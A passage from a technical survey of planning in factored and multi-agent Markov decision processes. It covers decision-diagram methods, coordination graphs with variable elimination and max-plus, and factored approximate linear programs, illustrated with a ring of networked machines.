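The trees had a slight advantage because they could use three-valued variables directly, while SPUDD had to split each into two yes-or-no variables, which created some states that never occur. The largest problem has about 64 million states when counted with the original variables. Ordinary value iteration over a list of states took 895 and 4,579 seconds on the two smallest problems and ran out of memory on the larger ones. Another version of factory1 adds only a variable that affects nothing. Its solution has the same 2,169 nodes and 178 leaves, but the running time rose to 462 seconds because SPUDD multiplies the transition diagrams together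 in advance, including those for irrelevant variables.

Hoey and colleagues also tested two artificial problems at opposite extremes. In the first, called Linear, the value function has only $n+1$ distinct values for $n$ variables, and SPUDD's time grew slowly while ordinary value iteration's grew exponentially. In the second, Expon, the only reward comes when all variables are true, and the best policy has to pass through all $2^n$ states in the order of a binary counter, so each state is a different number of steps from the goal and has a different value. Both methods took exponential time, and with 12 variables SPUDD was slower than ordinary value iteration but took less than ten times as long. The goal reward had to be $10^{16}$ to keep discounting over 4,096 steps from making the most distant values practically zero.

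Real problems usually lie between these extremes, with many values that are close but not identical. Boutilier and Dearden (1996), in *Approximate Value Trees in Structured Dynamic Programming*, therefore pruned value trees so that a leaf could stand for a range of values. APRICODD applies the same idea to decision diagrams. After each sweep it merges leaves whose combined range is below a chosen limit, and the midpoint of the range then stands for all the states in it. Here is what St-Aubin and colleagues measured on a problem with 28 yes-or-no variables:

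| Merging limit | Time (seconds) | Leaves | Policy's difference from optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (exact) | 271 | 527 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 562 | 117 | 0.13 percent |
| 3 percent | 113 | 58 | 5.45 percent |
| 4 percent | 69 | 48 | 1.20 percent |
| 10 percent | 6 | 15 | 11.33 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.04 | 1 | 31.25 percent |

Light merging was slower than exact planning because the merging itself takes time and a few states with extreme values kept the number of sweeps at 44. With a 4 percent limit, 12 sweeps were enough. The error does not rise steadily with the limit, as the 3 and 4 percent rows show, because the guarantee covers the approximate value function but not the policy a planner derives from it. The paper applies the method to problems with up to 34 billion states.

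Diagram size also depended on the order of the variables, with random orders giving diagrams up to three times larger than the order the problems' designers had chosen. Automatic reordering during planning more than made up for this, and the best methods shrank the diagrams by up to a factor of seven.

### Sums with too many values

A decision diagram needs a separate leaf for each distinct value, so it can become very large when rewards are additive, as they typically are in multi-agent systems. Suppose three machines earn 1, 2 and 4 per step when they work. Their total can be any whole number from 0 to 7, with a different total for each of the eight joint states. If no two subsets of $k$ machines earn the same total, there are $2^k$ totals. For 30 such machines, the diagram of the reward alone needs more than a billion leaves, while a list of the earnings has 30 numbers.

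When the machines are identical, the value function has few distinct values at first. If each of 30 machines earns 1 when working, the total takes only 31 values, and a decision diagram with 465 internal nodes can represent it by counting the working machines. A tree would still need $2^{30}$ leaves, because no branch can determine the count without covering all 30 variables. In the ring, though, the value depends on more detail after each sweep of value iteration. After the second sweep, it depends on how many machines have failed and how many separate runs of failures there are, which gives 227 distinct values. The third sweep adds patterns of three machines, and the fourth adds patterns of four. Rotating the ring leaves the value unchanged, so the number of distinct values can never exceed 35.8 million, but this limit is still far larger than the 240 numbers needed to specify the model.

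Guestrin and colleagues represent such functions by rules that may overlap. Each rule has a context and a number, and the value of a state is the sum of the numbers of all rules whose contexts fit it. In their example of building a house, three separate rules give 100 each for finished plumbing, wiring and painting. A function with $k$ overlapping rules can take up to $2^k$ different values, whereas a tree with $k$ leaves can take only $k$. Rules can also represent any tree, using one rule for each leaf.

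Sanner (2008) developed another remedy, affine algebraic decision diagrams, whose edges carry a constant to add and a factor to multiply by. With these diagrams, thirty independent earnings take 30 nodes, one per machine. Expon also becomes small, even though all its values differ. With three variables and a discount factor of 0.99, its eight values are $0.99^7,0.99^6,\dots,0.99^0$, and each true variable multiplies the value by its own fixed factor, $0.99^{-1}$, $0.99^{-2}$ or $0.99^{-4}$. But the ring's value function is neither a sum nor a product of one-machine terms. After $k$ sweeps, its terms each cover $k$ machines and overlap, so a diagram that goes around the ring must keep separate branches for different states of the last $k-1$ machines.

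In his 2000 survey, Boutilier also describes how a planner can exploit additive rewards. The planner can build a smaller MDP for each part of the reward, containing only the variables relevant to that part, solve each one, and use the solutions to guide the search for an overall policy. This works well if the sets of relevant variables are small. In the ring, machine 5's earnings eventually depend on every machine, so the MDP for machine 5 would be as large as the original.

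### Decision diagrams against sums of small functions

Guestrin and colleagues compared APRICODD directly with their own method, which approximates the value function by a weighted sum of small functions that the designer chooses in advance, and computes the weights with a linear program. They ran both methods on Linear, Expon and a richer version of SysAdmin. Linear and Expon each have as many actions as variables, and the goal is again to make all the variables true.

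On Linear, both methods found the same policy in polynomial time. APRICODD was faster, because the value function has few distinct values and the diagram software is highly optimised. On Expon, APRICODD's time grew exponentially with the number of variables. The sum used one function per variable plus a constant, so it had $n+1$ weights, and the linear program found an optimal policy in polynomial time. The policy can be optimal even if the approximate values are inaccurate, because it depends only on which action has the highest estimated value in each state.

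The third problem, Process-SysAdmin, is closer to a real multi-agent system. Each machine has the three-valued status and load of the multi-agent SysAdmin, plus a selector that determines which neighbour it receives a packet from. Machines earn rewards for finished processes, dead machines make their neighbours more likely to fail, and an administrator can reboot one machine per step. Up to four or five machines, the two methods had similar running times and policy quality. With more machines, APRICODD's running time rose steeply and its policies got worse, in both the ring and the star-shaped network. The limit on the diagram's size grew with the number of machines ($4000+400n$), but the number of different values grew much faster, so the diagram merged states that called for different actions.

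The comparison was reasonably fair to APRICODD. Its developers helped to choose its settings, and Guestrin and colleagues tried several growth rates for the size limit and kept the one that worked best for it. Both methods ran on Pentium III machines with a gigabyte of memory. But two of the three problems were designed to show the best and worst cases for decision diagrams, and the third has additive rewards, which suit a value function written as a sum. The results are therefore better evidence of which structure favours which method than of how often each structure occurs in practice.

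Decision diagrams also require less design work, which running times do not measure. APRICODD identifies which variables matter while it plans, whereas the linear method needs a designer to supply the small functions. Guestrin and colleagues suggest starting with one function per variable and adding functions for pairs of variables linked in the network, but had no general procedure for choosing the functions.

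Context-specific structure can be combined with sums, and earlier experiments in the same paper show when this helps. The linear program can use either complete tables of the small functions or overlapping rules. In a star where one central machine affects all the others, the tables were small and the table version was much faster, because managing rules takes extra computation. In the ring, rules became faster only for larger networks and functions of pairs of machines. When Guestrin and colleagues reversed the star so that every machine could affect the centre, the tables grew exponentially with the number of machines. The rules did not, because the centre receives a packet from only one machine at each step, and the rule version solved the problem in polynomial time.

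## How can many agents choose a joint action without trying every combination?

A ring of 30 machines has about a billion joint actions. If the value of a joint action is a sum of local payoffs that each depend on only a few agents' actions, each one is quick to evaluate and the search for the best one is much shorter. A planner can derive such payoffs from a factored model and an approximate value function.

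### The coordination graph

Guestrin and colleagues use a coordination graph to show which agents have to choose together. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents if some local payoff depends on both their actions. This graph can differ from the network that connects the machines. In the ring, if the approximate value function is a sum of one-machine terms, each local payoff depends on only one agent's action, because a reboot directly affects only one machine. The coordination graph then has no edges, and every agent can choose alone. If the value function also has terms for pairs of adjacent machines, the coordination graph is a ring.

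Suppose four agents each decide whether to act, and the pairs (1,2), (2,4), (1,3) and (3,4) have payoffs. A pair earns 3 if exactly one of its members acts, 1 if neither does and 0 if both do. Agent 1 adds 1 to the total when it acts. With $a_i=1$ if agent $i$ acts and $a_i=0$ if it waits, the total is

$$Q(a)=Q_1(a_1)+Q_{12}(a_1,a_2)+Q_{13}(a_1,a_3)+Q_{24}(a_2,a_4)+Q_{34}(a_3,a_4)$$

The agents cannot reliably find the best joint action by improving their own choices one at a time. If agents 2 and 3 act and the others wait, the total is 12, and a change by any single agent lowers the total to 8 or less. A better joint action exists, but all four agents have to change at once to reach it.

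### Eliminating one agent at a time

Variable elimination finds the best joint action exactly. Bertelè and Brioschi described the technique in 1972, and a nearly identical algorithm answers queries in Bayesian networks. Instead of adding up all the payoffs and then searching, it maximises over one agent's action at a time. Only two payoffs depend on agent 4's action, so that maximum can move inside the sum:

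$$\max_{a_1,a_2,a_3}\Big[Q_1(a_1)+Q_{12}(a_1,a_2)+Q_{13}(a_1,a_3)+\max_{a_4}\big[Q_{24}(a_2,a_4)+Q_{34}(a_3,a_4)\big]\Big]$$

The inner maximum depends on what agents 2 and 3 do. Agent 4 computes it for all four cases, stores the results in a new table $e_4(a_2,a_3)$ and notes its best response in each case:

| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Payoff if agent 4 acts | Payoff if agent 4 waits | $e_4$ | Best response |
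|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 6 | 2 | 6 | act |
| waits | acts | 3 | 4 | 4 | wait |
| acts | waits | 3 | 4 | 4 | wait |
| acts | acts | 0 | 6 | 6 | wait |

The table $e_4$ replaces $Q_{24}$ and $Q_{34}$, which leaves a problem with three agents. Agents 2 and 3 had no payoff in common at the start, but $e_4$ now links them. Agent 3 goes next. Its action appears in $Q_{13}$ and $e_4$, so its best response depends on agents 1 and 2:

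| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff if agent 3 acts | Payoff if agent 3 waits | $e_3$ | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 7 | either |
| waits | acts | 3 + 6 = 9 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 | act |
| acts | waits | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | wait |
| acts | acts | 0 + 6 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 | wait |

Agent 2 combines $Q_{12}$ with $e_3$ and has to consider only agent 1:

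| Agent 1 | Payoff if agent 2 acts | Payoff if agent 2 waits | $e_2$ | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | 3 + 9 = 12 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 12 | act |
| acts | 0 + 7 = 7 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 12 | wait |

Agent 1 now compares 12 for waiting with 12 + 1 = 13 for acting, and chooses to act. This ends the forward pass, which gives the best total but not yet the full joint action.

The backward pass recovers the choices in reverse order. Agent 1 acts, so agent 2 waits. Because agent 1 acts and agent 2 waits, agent 3 waits. Because agents 2 and 3 both wait, agent 4 acts. Each of the four pairs has exactly one acting member, which gives 12 in total, and agent 1's extra payoff brings this to 13.

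The general algorithm repeats three steps until no agent is left. It picks an agent, collects every function that depends on that agent's action, and replaces them with one new function, which is their sum maximized over that action. The new function depends on the actions of all the other agents that appeared in the collected functions.

For four agents this is slower than brute force, because the three tables and the final comparison contain 22 candidate sums and there are only 16 joint actions. In a ring of $n$ agents with two actions each, the same procedure takes $8n-10$ sums, while there are $2^n$ joint actions. Elimination is faster from five agents on, and for 30 agents it takes 230 sums instead of 1.07 billion.

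### Induced width

The work depends mainly on the largest table that elimination creates, because a table over $w$ agents with $M$ actions each has $M^w$ entries. The number of agents in that table is the induced width of the graph under the chosen order, and the smallest induced width over all orders is the treewidth. A chain has treewidth 1, because eliminating from one end creates tables over a single agent, and a ring of any length has treewidth 2. At a fixed width, the work grows linearly with the number of agents.

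A small number of neighbours does not guarantee a small treewidth. On a square grid, each agent has at most four neighbours, but elimination has to work its way across the grid, and at some point its table must cover about as many agents as one row contains. Bodlaender, Bonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs (and related results)*, recall the known result that the treewidth of an $n$ by $r$ grid is the smaller of $n$ and $r$. For 100 agents, the common layouts compare as follows:

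| Coordination graph, 100 agents | Most neighbours of any agent | Treewidth | Largest table, 2 actions | Largest table, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| star | 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| ring | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 by 10 grid | 4 | 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 million |
| every pair linked | 99 | 99 | $6\times10^{29}$ | $2\times10^{69}$ |

A 10 by 10 grid is easy when agents have two actions. The largest table has about a million entries at 20 by 20, a billion at 30 by 30, and $10^{15}$ at 50 by 50, although no agent has more neighbours than before. A 4 by 250 grid has 1,000 agents but a treewidth of only 4. The amount of computation therefore depends on the structure of the whole graph, and it scales with neighbourhood size for rings and chains but not for grids.

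No exact algorithm is fast on all sparse coordination graphs unless P = NP. If each pair of neighbours earns 1 when exactly one of them acts and 0 otherwise, finding the best joint action is the maximum-cut problem from graph theory, which is NP-hard even when every node has exactly three neighbours.

The star shows the opposite case, in which one agent has 99 neighbours but elimination still takes little computation if the outer agents go first, because each table then covers only the central agent. Eliminating the central agent first would also lead to an optimal joint action, but it is infeasible because its table covers the other 99 agents.

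Finding the best order is hard. Arnborg, Corneil and Proskurowski proved in 1987 that deciding whether a graph has treewidth at most $k$ is NP-complete, and Bodlaender and colleagues showed that this remains true when every node has exactly three neighbours. Their proof constructs such graphs with arbitrarily large treewidth. In practice, planners use simple rules, such as eliminating the agent that currently has the fewest neighbours. If the coordination graph stays the same from step to step, they need to look for an order only once.

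Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, measured the width that this rule produces on 3,000 random graphs of 15 agents. The mean width was 1.2 for graphs with an average of one to two neighbours per agent, 3.0 for two to three, 4.9 for three to four, and 6.4 for four to five. Width grew faster than the number of neighbours because eliminating an agent can link others that had no direct connection.

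### What the agents observe and send

During execution, the agents repeat the procedure at every time step with payoffs that depend on the current state. Guestrin and colleagues point out that each agent only needs to observe the state variables that its own local payoff depends on. In the ring of machines, a payoff built from a term for machine $i$ alone involves machines $i-1$ and $i$, and a payoff built from a term for machines $i$ and $i+1$ involves machines $i-1$, $i$ and $i+1$.

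In the four-agent example, agent 4 sends the four numbers of $e_4$ to agent 3, agent 3 sends four numbers to agent 2, and agent 2 sends two numbers to agent 1. In the backward pass, the agents send only their chosen actions. In a ring of 30 agents with two actions each, the forward pass transmits 114 numbers. On a 30 by 30 grid, some agent would have to send a table with about a billion entries, so a large induced width limits communication as well as computation.

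If the agents cannot communicate while acting, each can run the whole algorithm itself, but Kok and Vlassis note that this requires common knowledge. Every agent must know the elimination order, all the payoffs and the state variables they depend on. The agents also need the same rule for breaking ties. Without agent 1's extra payoff, the example has two best joint actions, each worth 12. Either only agents 1 and 4 act, or only agents 2 and 3 act. If agents 1 and 4 choose the first option and agents 2 and 3 choose the second, all four act and the total is 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this as the gap between planning for a team as one decision maker and having its members choose separately. Treating the team as one agent preserves the optimal value but does not determine which optimal joint action its members will pick.

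### Passing messages instead

Variable elimination gives no answer until both passes are complete, which is a problem for a team that must act at a deadline. Kok and Vlassis therefore proposed max-plus, an approximate method based on an algorithm for finding the most probable configuration of a probabilistic network. Each agent $i$ repeatedly sends every neighbour $j$ a message with one number for each action that $j$ could take:

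$$\mu_{ij}(a_j)=\max_{a_i}\Big[Q_i(a_i)+Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)+\sum_{k\in\Gamma(i)\setminus\{j\}}\mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big]+c_{ij}$$

Here $\Gamma(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours in the coordination graph. The message estimates the payoff that agent $i$ and the agents beyond it can get if $j$ takes action $a_j$. It leaves out the message from $j$ to $i$ so that $i$ does not send $j$'s own information back to $j$. The constant $c_{ij}$ subtracts the average of the message to keep the values from growing. At any time, each agent can add its own payoff to the incoming messages and choose the action with the highest sum.

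Max-plus sends messages only along the original edges and never builds a table over an agent's neighbours. On a 30 by 30 grid with two actions per agent, one round takes about 14,000 small sums. The computation per round is proportional to the number of edges and does not depend on the induced width.

Message passing is guaranteed to find an optimal joint action only when the graph has no cycles. On a tree, the messages stop changing after a finite number of rounds, and the resulting choices are optimal if each agent has a single best action. If there are ties, the agents also have to tell one another their choices in a fixed order. On a graph with a cycle, information an agent sends can travel around the cycle and return to that agent, which then treats it as new.

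In the four-agent cycle, if all messages start at zero and every agent updates at once, the agents have the right joint action after two rounds and the messages settle after nine. By then, agent 1 estimates that acting is better than waiting by 5. The true difference is 13 − 12 = 1, but agent 1's extra payoff has gone around the cycle and been counted again. The error does not change the choice here. Without the extra payoff, every message would rate both actions equally, and the agents would have no basis for choosing between the two best joint actions. In other graphs with cycles, the messages may never settle.

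Kok and Vlassis added a safeguard called the anytime version, which computes the total payoff of the current joint action after each round and keeps the best joint action found so far. This is easy if a central computer runs the algorithm. If the agents run it themselves, they have to pass their payoffs up a tree that connects all of them and send the total back down, so they do it only occasionally.

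In their tests on the 15-agent graphs, max-plus always ran for 100 rounds, with random payoffs on the edges. For graphs with an average of about five neighbours per agent, the times were:

| Actions per agent | Joint actions | Variable elimination | Max-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 billion | 23.8 seconds | 10 milliseconds |
| 10 | $10^{15}$ | 340 seconds | 32 milliseconds |

The 340-second average understates the difference because it covers only the graphs that variable elimination could finish. With ten actions, variable elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 graphs with more than four neighbours per agent. Below about 2.5 neighbours per agent, however, it was the faster method as well as the exact one.

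Plain max-plus came close to the optimum within a few rounds on graphs with fewer than two neighbours per agent. It did worse on denser graphs, often swinging between good and bad joint actions. The anytime version reached near-optimal payoffs on all the sets of graphs. But Kok and Vlassis measured quality against the exact optimum, so for ten actions the comparison leaves out the graphs on which elimination failed, where an approximate method is most needed.

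They also tested teams of 12 agents that had to learn the pair payoffs from rewards. Each agent had four actions, which makes about 17 million joint actions. On the densest graphs, the best learner reached 97.7 percent of the optimum with elimination and 96.5 percent with anytime max-plus. Agents that learned separately reached 83.7 percent, less than the 91.0 percent from trying random joint actions and remembering the best. Most of the gain thus came from learning payoffs for pairs, and replacing the exact maximum with max-plus lowered the result by only 1.2 percentage points.

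The method has since become part of larger planners. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) uses it in place of variable elimination inside Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures from the current state. The planner must choose a joint action at every simulated step, so the speed of each choice matters much more than it would for a single decision.

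### Newer work on coordination graphs

One recent approach does the work of elimination during training. In *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Tang and Jing (2025) have the agents choose in a fixed order, with each agent's policy taking into account the choices of certain earlier agents. They prove that the team's policy is globally optimal if no agent can improve its own part and each agent knows the choices of all earlier agents that share an edge with it or with any later agent. In the four-agent cycle, agent 2 must then know agent 1's choice, agent 3 those of agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 those of agents 2 and 3. These are the same agents that index the tables $e_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$. The policies are in effect best-response tables learned in advance, so at execution the agents need only something like the backward pass.

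The grid remains hard to solve under this condition. Whatever order the agents choose in, some agent in an $n$ by $n$ grid has to know at least $n$ earlier choices, and a table over those choices grows exponentially with $n$. A neural network can take the choices as inputs without storing such a table, but it has to generalise to combinations that were rare in training.

Ding and colleagues confirmed the theory on small games with star, ring, tree and mesh graphs, where policies that ignored the other agents' choices often got stuck in worse outcomes. Policies that took those choices into account had only a slight advantage in controlling nine traffic lights on a 3 by 3 road network. On a difficult map of the video game StarCraft II, adding a few dependencies between agents improved a standard learning method, while letting every agent depend on all earlier ones made it worse. They built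 the coordination graph for that map themselves and tested no other maps, so the result is modest support for sparse dependencies in complex tasks.

Other researchers have the learning algorithm find the graph. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) lists about ten such methods since Deep Coordination Graphs, a neural-network version of coordination graphs that uses max-plus-style message passing. Some learn sparse edges that depend on the situation, and one, Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs, is designed to avoid the heavy computation that exact maximisation requires on dense graphs. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead learns mixtures of several fully connected graphs. Its method learned to coordinate on a task called Gather within a million training episodes, whereas two standard methods without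 a graph did not.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also link every pair of agents, in a task where up to ten must cover target positions without colliding. Each pair has one learned payoff for coverage and another for avoiding collisions, and the team maximises the first plus $\lambda$ times the second. Suppose one action scores 10 for coverage and −5 for safety, and another scores 9 and −1. At $\lambda=0$ the first action is better, but at $\lambda=0.5$ the second scores higher, 8.5 against 7.5. Changing $\lambda$ therefore makes the team more or less cautious without retraining.

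Ten agents form 45 pairs, and variable elimination would save nothing over trying every combination because the treewidth is nine. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use max-plus with damping, which mixes each new message with the old one to reduce swings. With three agents, the method covered 70 to 82 percent of the targets at safety levels of 93 to 99 percent, a range no other method in the comparison reached. With ten agents, one of the other methods matched its coverage in some settings, but with less consistent results. The team names the growing number of pairs as a limitation and suggests sparser graphs.

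Whatever the maximisation method, a sum of pair payoffs cannot represent some rewards, such as one that a team earns only when three particular agents all act. Kok and Vlassis describe how to represent such a reward by adding an artificial agent whose actions are the joint actions of the group, and linking it to each member by a pair payoff. The number of actions this agent needs grows exponentially with the size of the group. If each member has two actions, it needs eight for a group of three and about a billion for a group of 30.

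Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, see this as a reason to give up sums of pair payoffs. They build a graph with one node for each action of each agent, and a neural network learns which actions fit together. Each agent receives a summary of this graph, and then all agents choose at the same time. In coordination games where each agent sees only part of the situation, their method succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 25 percent for other learning methods. Part of this gap may arise because the summary combines all agents' observations, while each independent policy uses only its own agent's. Since the graph connects every action with every other, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of agents, even when their interactions are sparse.

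## How can a value function be computed without listing the states?

Variable elimination picks a good joint action quickly, but it needs local payoffs derived from a value function. The exact value function of a 30-machine ring has a billion entries and no short formula, so planners look for a short approximation they can compute without visiting every state.

### Sums of small functions

Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, argued that many value functions are nearly additive, meaning that a sum of functions of a few variables each comes close to them. They proposed what is now called a factored value function:

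$$\hat V(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,h_j(x)$$

The designer chooses the basis functions $h_j$ in advance, each depending on a small set of variables, so only the weights $w_j$ are unknown. For the ring, a simple choice is the constant function 1 and one indicator per machine, which is 1 if the machine works and 0 if it has failed. A ring of 30 machines then has 31 weights.

A ring of three machines shows what such a sum cannot represent. Its optimal value is 55.38 if all three machines work, 53.73 if one has failed, 52.79 if two have failed and 52.61 if all have failed. Repairing the last failed machine adds 1.66, but repairing one when all three have failed adds only 0.17, because a lone working machine has a failed predecessor and will probably fail. With one indicator per machine, a working machine adds the same amount in every state. Indicators for pairs of adjacent machines, which are 1 only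 if both work, can represent some of the difference.

### Backprojection

To choose actions, a planner needs the expected value of the next state, which is a sum over $2^{30}$ possible next states. Because $\hat V$ is a sum, the expectation splits into one expectation per basis function:

$$\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\sum_j w_j h_j(x')=\sum_j w_j\,g_j(x,a),\qquad g_j(x,a)=\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,h_j(x')$$

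The function $g_j$ is the backprojection of $h_j$. Suppose $h_j$ is the indicator $h_5$ of machine 5. The product formula for the transitions allows the planner to separate machine 5's factor from the others:

$$g_5(x,a)=\sum_{x_5'}P_5(x_5'\mid x_4,x_5,a_5)\,h_5(x_5')\;\prod_{i\neq5}\Big[\sum_{x_i'}P_i(x_i'\mid x_{i-1},x_i,a_i)\Big]$$

Each bracket sums the probabilities of all of one machine's possible next states, so it equals 1. Only the probability that machine 5 works at the next step remains, so a single lookup in that machine's table replaces the sum over a billion next states. The table gives this probability as 1 after a reboot and otherwise as 0.95, 0.475, 0.0475 or 0.0238.

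In general, the backprojection depends on the parents of the variables in the basis function. For example, the backprojection of the indicator that machines 5 and 6 both work depends on the states of machines 4, 5 and 6 and on two agents' actions. If machine 4 has failed, machines 5 and 6 work and nobody reboots, the backprojection equals $0.475\times0.95\approx0.451$. A basis function with more variables gives a backprojection with more variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of parents.

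Backprojection can also handle some correlated events. Guestrin and colleagues note that an arrow between next-state variables adds only current-state ancestors to the scope. A site-wide power cut with a fixed probability of 0.01 has no such ancestors, so machine 5's backprojection still covers only machines 4 and 5, and the values in its table are multiplied by 0.99.

### The approximate linear program

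The exact linear program has one unknown per joint state. Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed in 1985 to replace these unknowns with a weighted sum of basis functions, which leaves only the weights to find:

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_j \alpha_j w_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j w_j h_j(x)\ \ge\ R(x,a)+\gamma\sum_j w_j\,g_j(x,a)\quad\text{for all }x,a$$

The objective is an average of $\hat V$ over the joint states, and $\alpha_j$ is the average of $h_j$ under the same distribution. If that distribution is uniform, the coefficient of a machine's indicator is 1/2. The constraints keep $\hat V(x)$ at or above the optimal value in every state. If the constant function is in the basis, the program has a feasible solution, because a large enough weight on it satisfies every constraint.

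There are now few unknowns, but there is still one constraint for every combination of joint state and joint action. In the multi-agent SysAdmin problem with 30 machines, using an indicator for each value of each machine's status and load gives only 180 unknowns. Each machine has nine states and two actions, so there are $9^{30}\times2^{30}\approx4.5\times10^{37}$ constraints.

Researchers deal with so many constraints in several ways. De Farias and Van Roy, who developed much of the theory of this program, use only a random sample of the constraints in their experiments. Schuurmans and Patrascu start with a few constraints, solve the program, use variable elimination to find a violated constraint, add it and solve again. Guestrin and colleagues rewrite the whole set as a smaller equivalent set.

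### The factored linear program

Their rewriting starts from the fact that all constraints hold if and only if the most demanding one does. In their multi-agent paper, Guestrin and colleagues therefore replace the $4.5\times10^{37}$ constraints with a single one:

$$0\ \ge\ \max_{x,a}\Big[R(x,a)+\sum_j w_j\big(\gamma g_j(x,a)-h_j(x)\big)\Big]$$

The reward, the basis functions and their backprojections each depend on few variables, so the bracket is a sum of small functions. If the weights were known, variable elimination could compute the maximum by treating each state variable as another agent's action. But the weights are unknown, and a maximum is not a linear expression. The elimination can instead be run symbolically. Each entry of each intermediate table becomes a new unknown $u$, and linear inequalities force $u$ to be at least as large as every option it should be the maximum of.

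In the ring with one indicator per machine, agent 5's action appears only in machine 5's terms, so it can go first. If machine 4 has failed and machine 5 works, there are two options, not rebooting and rebooting:

$$u_5(\text{failed},\text{working})\ \ge\ 1+0.95\cdot0.475\,w_5-w_5$$
$$u_5(\text{failed},\text{working})\ \ge\ 0.95\,w_5-w_5$$

Similar inequalities cover the other three combinations of machines 4 and 5. Once all the actions are gone, the machines' states follow. Machine 30's state appears in the tables $u_{30}(x_{29},x_{30})$ and $u_1(x_{30},x_1)$, so its elimination creates a table $e$ over machines 29 and 1, with one inequality for each value of $x_{30}$:

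$$e(x_{29},x_1)\ \ge\ u_{30}(x_{29},x_{30})+u_1(x_{30},x_1)$$

Machine 29 is eliminated next, and so on around the ring. The last elimination leaves one number, and the final constraint requires that number plus the constant function's contribution, $(\gamma-1)w_0$, to be at most zero.

The short program allows exactly the same weights as the long one, even though the new unknowns need not equal the maxima they stand for. Suppose some weights and some values of $u$ and $e$ satisfy all the new inequalities. For any joint state and joint action, combining the inequalities for those choices, from the first table to the last, gives the original constraint. Conversely, if the weights satisfy every original constraint, setting each new unknown to its true maximum satisfies all the new inequalities.

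| Machines in the ring | Constraints, one per joint state and action | Unknowns in the factored program | Inequalities in the factored program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 23 | 39 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 86 | 151 |
| 30 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 266 | 471 |
| 100 | $1.6\times10^{60}$ | 896 | 1,591 |

For very small problems, the rewriting may not make the program smaller. In Guestrin and colleagues' example of a ring of four machines with one administrator, the explicit program has 5 unknowns and 80 inequalities, while the factored version has 149 unknowns, 115 inequalities and 89 equations, many of which only name table entries.

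The size of the factored linear program is exponential in the induced width of a graph that contains both the state variables and the actions. This graph can be wider than the coordination graph the agents use while acting, because they know the current state by then. With one indicator per machine, the ring's coordination graph has no edges, but the linear program still has to eliminate a cycle of 30 state variables.

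The only approximation comes from the choice of basis functions, since the expectations and the set of constraints are exact. The optimal value function is generally not a weighted sum of the chosen functions, so even the best weights may give wrong values and perhaps a wrong policy.

### The solution for the ring

For the ring with one indicator per machine, the program can be solved by hand. Every machine gets a weight of 0.955, and the constant is 18.14 times the number of machines. A working machine therefore contributes 19.09 to the total value and a failed one 18.14, the same values as for a single machine without neighbours. The tightest constraints are for two states, one where every machine works and one where every machine has failed. Neither state has a working machine with a failed predecessor, so the damage that failures do to successors does not affect the solution.

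The approximation overestimates the value. In the ring of three, the approximate value is 57.28 when all machines work, against the true 55.38, and the largest error in any state is 2.60, or about 5 percent. The policy is still optimal. Rebooting a working machine whose predecessor has failed reduces the immediate reward by 1 and adds only $0.95\times0.525\times0.955\approx0.48$ to the expected discounted future value. Rebooting a failed machine doesn't reduce the immediate reward and adds at least 0.86 to the future value. Each agent therefore reboots its machine exactly when the machine has failed.

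Much of the error comes from the linear program's one-sided constraints, which do not allow the approximation to fall below the optimal value in any state. For the ring of three, the best possible sum of these functions is within 0.37 of the optimal value in every state, but it is below the optimum in some states, so the linear program excludes it. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012) question whether this restriction is right for approximation and study a version that relaxes it in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program*.

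### Policy iteration with an approximate value function

Policy iteration can use the same basis functions. Its evaluation step then needs a rule for choosing their weights, since no weighted sum satisfies the policy's equations exactly. Early methods minimised the squared error, weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2000) shows how this can go wrong.

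One example has four states in a row, numbered 0 to 3, and two actions, "left" and "right", that each move in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. Only the two middle states earn a reward, so the best policy moves towards the middle from both sides. The value function is approximated by a parabola over the state numbers, and the fit gives more weight to states that the current policy visits more often. Under the policy that always chooses "right", the system spends 89 percent of its time in state 3 and only 0.1 percent in state 0, so the parabola is accurate on the right but wrongly gives state 0 a higher value than state 1. The improvement step then chooses "left" everywhere, the next fit has the mirror-image error, and the method alternates between the two bad policies forever. If the fit weights all states equally, the method finds the optimal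 policy in two rounds.

Koller and Parr also showed that the basis function weights can be computed directly for any choice of state weights, by solving a system with one equation per basis function. But the equations require averages over all the states in which the policy takes a given action, and computing these averages can require solving a hard counting problem for every branch of the policy.

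Guestrin and colleagues replaced squared error with the max norm, the largest error in any state. Each evaluation then finds the weights that minimise

$$\phi=\max_x\Big|\hat V(x)-R(x,\pi(x))-\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,\pi(x))\,\hat V(x')\Big|$$

This is also a linear program. It has one more unknown than there are basis functions and two constraints per state, one for errors in each direction. The factored construction compresses these constraints as before.

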